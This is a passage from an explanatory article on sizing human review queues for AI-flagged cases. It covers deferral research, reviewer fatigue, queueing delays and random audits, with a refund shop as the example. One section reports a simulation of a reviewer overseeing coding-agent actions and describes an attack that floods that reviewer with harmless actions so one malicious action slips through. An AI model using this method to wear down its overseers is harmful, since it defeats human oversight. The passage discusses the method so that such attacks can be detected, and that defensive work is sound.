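The best of these queues has 300 cases if the clerk never tires and 150 if they do. A clerk who tires catches fewer wrong refunds with a queue of 542 cases than with a queue of 85. But 85 is too few, because the next 65 cases contain enough errors to justify the attention they take.

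These results depend on the invented decline. English mammogram readers detected about as many cancers late in a long session as at the start, so the fatigue term would be close to zero for reviewers like them.

A catch rate can fall for reasons other than tiredness. As the queue grows from 85 to 542, the share of wrong refunds in it drops from 41% to 8%, so the low-prevalence effect could make even a fresh clerk miss more. The formula works the same way whatever the cause, but the remedy differs. If volume is the problem, a second clerk would help. Two clerks with 150 cases each would catch 87% of the 43 wrong refunds in the queue of 300, which would raise the best daily value from £12,800 to £13,400. If rarity is the problem, a second clerk would not solve it, because each clerk would still see the same mix of cases. The shop would need a more precise trigger.

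### When cases have to wait

Even a reviewer who never tires can fall behind. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a language model that can answer a question itself or send it to a queue of experts. They replace the fixed cost of a review with a "marginal cost of deferral", which adds the future delay that one more case causes. Under the best policy, the model defers when the expected cost of an error exceeds this marginal cost, so the threshold changes with the backlog.

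Suppose each waiting refund costs the shop 20p in goodwill for every review the clerk completes. If nine refunds are waiting and no more arrive, a tenth will wait for ten reviews, including its own, and cost £2. The cost of sending it rises from £5 to £7, and the threshold from 1.4% to 1.9%. With 49 refunds waiting, the threshold would be 4.2%.

Delays grow quickly when reviewers have little spare time. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models AI-assisted work as a queue. In its model, the average wait is proportional to ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the team is busy. Going from 80% to 95% busy makes the wait almost five times as long, although the team does less than a fifth more work. A shop that wants its clerk to read carefully therefore shouldn't plan to fill the whole day with interrupts.

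Bartolucci and Vivo also show that when a team is congested, the rational response is to check only riskier drafts and spend less time on each one. Scrutiny is then weakest when it may matter most. Missed errors can later lead to complaints and corrections, which take up more of the same people's time. The shop should include that time in L, or the calculation will underestimate the loss from skipping reviews.

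A threshold that rises with the backlog can turn into a cap like U.S. Bank's. To prevent this, the shop should count the refunds it would have sent to the reviewer if the queue had been empty.

### Assigning fraud alerts to nine analysts

Researchers who study *learning to defer* develop methods for deciding when a model should hand a case to a person. Many of these methods assume that the person has unlimited time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeCCaF, a method that includes limits on how many cases each person can take. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company.

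DeCCaF was tested on a public dataset of one million bank-account applications, which a program had generated from anonymised real ones. Of these, 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided them among nine analysts and a second model that could decide cases itself.

DeCCaF uses one model to estimate the chance that an application is fraudulent. A second model learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to be right about a particular type of case. This model needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, whereas earlier methods typically needed every analyst to judge every case. A solver then looks for the assignment of cases that minimizes the expected cost of errors while keeping everyone within their limit.

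The researchers tested six scenarios, combining two alert rates with three ratios between the cost of a false alarm and that of a missed fraud. In one of the two scenarios with the main cost ratio, the average cost of errors per 100 alerts was:

| Who decides | Cost (one missed fraud = 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody: reject every flagged application | 4.79 |
| The second model alone | 4.58 |
| Analysts and model, assigned at random | 4.0 |
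| An earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 |

DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% across the six scenarios. It was significantly better than the alternatives in five of them. In the sixth, where false alarms had the lowest cost and the alert rate was lower, it did no better than random assignment.

The analysts were also synthetic. Alves and colleagues simulated their decisions by changing some of the correct answers, with a probability that depended on the application and on the analyst's invented strengths. In the scenario in the table, the analysts caught about 83% of the frauds they saw and wrongly rejected about 28% of the legitimate applications. Their error rates didn't change with workload, so DeCCaF shows how to divide a fixed amount of review among people with different strengths, but not how large that amount should be.

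Alves and colleagues point out that their method could give the best analyst all the hardest cases, which would make that analyst look worse in performance reviews. They suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases. This allows a fair comparison and shows whether an analyst's accuracy has changed.

### Deferring to people whose accuracy changes

In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) model a reviewer's accuracy as depending on how many cases they have already handled. For their method, FALCON, they assume accuracy rises as the reviewer warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a floor. In one set of simulations, reviewers started at 70% to 90% accuracy, peaked at 80% to 100% and ended at 40% to 50%. Only cases sent to the reviewer tired them, and they didn't recover until the next session.

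FALCON takes as input each new case and the number of cases the reviewer has already handled. It learns by trial and error which cases to send, while keeping the reviewer's share of the work within a set range. It may send a hard case to a fresh reviewer but leave an equally hard one to the model later, when the reviewer's accuracy has dropped below the model's.

The researchers tested FALCON on four sets of images: everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone, and photographs labelled by emotion. Each session had 100 or 200 images. They measured accuracy across every possible division of work between person and model and combined the results into a score out of 100. FALCON beat the best of four other methods by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

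FALCON's advantage was larger when reviewers tired faster. When Zhang and colleagues trained the methods for a particular fatigue pattern on the everyday objects, FALCON led by 0.8 points with reviewers who stayed accurate, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. This is expected, because the fatigue term disappears when the catch rate doesn't fall.

These tests used a simulated reviewer, which answered correctly with the probability set by the curve, however difficult the image was. One further test used results from a study of mammogram reading instead of the curve. In that study, a radiologist's correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still did best, but the answers were again simulated, and the images showed colon tissue rather than breast tissue. The much larger English study found no such decline. Sorting images into categories also differs from looking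 for one harmful case among hundreds.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, use a record of whether the person's recent answers were right instead of choosing a curve in advance. They tested their system partly on real answers from three people whose accuracy had changed while they labelled 200 images each. Overall accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points higher than with a method that ignored time, although the smallest gain could have been due to chance. The answers had already been recorded, so the people didn't work with the system, and being sent a different number of cases might have changed how they performed.

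In simulations with the same three accuracy curves, removing all feedback about recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Most of the benefit came from knowing how accuracy usually changed during a session. Feedback mattered more when the reviewer's accuracy changed unexpectedly. If a reviewer's pattern is stable, a simple rule such as "send fewer cases after 3 p.m." might provide much of the benefit.

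Systems like this can estimate a reviewer's accuracy only from the cases they send, so a system that has almost stopped sending cases can't detect that the reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending occasional cases to check.

### Turan's simulation of an overloaded reviewer

Turan applied the idea of a tiring reviewer to coding agents. Turan chose 125 agent actions for the test set, deliberately including many difficult ones, and labelled them by hand as safe (42), needing approval (52) or ones the system should block (31). Simple rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The system ran actions below a threshold and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer.

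The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of actions already reviewed, and on the capacity C:

reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C), once ℓ is above C

The reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of actions reviewed exceeds their capacity, C. With a capacity of 25, reliability falls to 50% after 50 actions and reaches its floor of 20% after 65. Sending a safe action for review therefore does harm by making the reviewer less reliable on dangerous actions that come later.

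Turan tried every threshold and calculated the share of dangerous actions that got through, either because the system ran them or because the reviewer missed them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if the system sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

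With a capacity of 25, sending 80 of the 125 actions would let about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones through. Sending all 125 would let about 47 through.

Turan attributes this result directly to the assumed fatigue curve. If the slope were zero, the reviewer would catch everything, and the best policy would be to send all 125 actions. The simulation shows that more review can be worse, but 64% isn't a target for a real system. The test set was also far more dangerous than ordinary work, since two-thirds of its actions needed attention.

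Turan's model also shows how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. If the system sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If it sends 26%, the reviewer stays reliable until the attacker has added about 100. At the shop, a fraudster could submit dozens of odd but valid claims before a false one. A sudden rise in harmless interrupts from one source is therefore a reason to investigate that source. A fixed daily limit on interrupts would make the attack easier.

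### Checking the rate with random audits

The shop's interrupts don't reveal the errors that the trigger missed. Saketos and colleagues face the same problem, because their system can find out whether an answer was right only by sending the question to an expert. If it overestimates the model's accuracy on one type of question, it stops sending those questions and the estimate is never corrected. They use a cautious estimate instead, so the system keeps sending questions until it has enough evidence.

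The refund shop can check a random sample of the refunds it paid without review. With the strict trigger, 15 of the 9,915 unflagged refunds are wrong each day, or one in 661. To find three wrong refunds, the shop would need to audit about 2,000. At the clerk's usual pace of 5 minutes 39 seconds each, that would take about 190 hours, or 24 working days. Spread over three months, the audits would come to about 31 a day.

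Finding three errors would still give only a rough answer, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 43 wrong refunds a day. Finding none would suggest that fewer than 15 a day were getting through, because if 15 were, the chance of finding none in 2,000 audits would be about 5%.

Auditors also face the low-prevalence effect, since they may look at several hundred correct refunds before they see a wrong one. The shop should plant test cases in the audits as well as in the clerk's queue. Otherwise, a low error count might only mean that the auditor has stopped looking.

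Deciding whether to move the cut-off takes far fewer audits with below-threshold sampling, which U.S. Bank once used, than with random sampling. In the example, four of the 65 refunds just below the strict trigger are wrong, so about 50 audits there would find three errors. That is 6%, well above the 3.3% threshold, but with so few audits the true share could be from 1% to 17%. If 200 audits over several days found 12 errors, the range would narrow to about 3% to 10%, and the shop could be fairly confident that those refunds should go to the clerk. The shop would still need random audits to check refunds with much lower scores.

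### Measuring whether the catch rate falls

The fatigue term depends on how much each extra case lowers the catch rate, which is hard to measure. The shop could alternate between weeks of short and long queues and plant test cases in both. It would need about 50 planted cases at each queue length to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 67%, the catch rates in the table for 85 and 542 interrupts. To have the same chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87%, it would need about 1,500 at each length.

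The shop therefore can't fine-tune the number of interrupts in this way. It can find out whether a much longer queue does serious damage and then assume a gradual decline in between. If the test shows no large fall, the shop can leave out the fatigue term and use the simpler threshold until it has better evidence. A wide range of queue lengths will probably be acceptable. In the table, the values at 85, 150 and 300 interrupts differ by only about 6%, but going to 542 costs more than £2,700 a day.

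### What to record and when to change the rate

For each reviewed case, the shop should record:

- the risk score, the rule that set off the trigger, and the versions of the model and threshold
- when the case arrived, when the clerk opened it and when they decided
- how many cases the clerk had already reviewed that day and how many were waiting
- the agent's recommendation, the clerk's decision and the reason for it
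- whether it was an ordinary interrupt, an audit or a planted test
- any later evidence about the right answer, such as a customer complaint.

The shop also needs the scores of refunds that nobody reviewed to work out which audits to do. With these records, it can compare catch rates early and late in the day, and check whether the clerk disagrees with the agent less often as cases pile up. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who oversees an agent shouldn't benefit from having its work approved. For the same reason, a manager with a target for fewer interrupts shouldn't run the audits. Mou and colleagues suggest using records of a person's accuracy only to decide which cases to send, not to monitor workers.

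The table shows how the shop could respond to different results.

| What the shop finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Refunds just below the cut-off are wrong more often than the threshold | Lower the cut-off, so the clerk sees more cases |
| The lowest-scoring refunds in the queue are wrong less often than the threshold | Raise the cut-off |
| The clerk misses more planted cases when the queue is long | Send each clerk fewer cases, and add a clerk if the cases are worth reviewing |
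| The clerk misses many planted cases even when the queue is short | Improve the information in the interrupt, the training or the time allowed |
| Audits find errors with scores close to zero | Add a rule or retrain the model, because a slightly lower cut-off won't catch them |
| The cost of a review or of an error changes | Recalculate the threshold |

Refunds below the cut-off may often be wrong while the clerk is already missing planted cases. Lowering the cut-off would then make the clerk's work worse, and raising it would let more errors through, so the shop needs another clerk or a more precise trigger. Until it has one, it should record how many refunds above the simple 1.4% threshold go unreviewed, so that managers can see the effect of the shortage.

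The shop should also reconsider the rate when the model is updated, even if its overall accuracy hasn't changed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, possibly because the second system's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. The shop should therefore increase its audits after an update until it knows what the new scores mean.

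Otherwise, the shop should change the cut-off by a small amount on a schedule, perhaps once a month. Changing it after every wrong refund would repeat the mistake in Deming's funnel experiment. But after a single very costly error, such as paying a false £5,000 claim, the shop can immediately start sending all claims of that size to the clerk, because there are few of them and each one easily justifies a £5 review.
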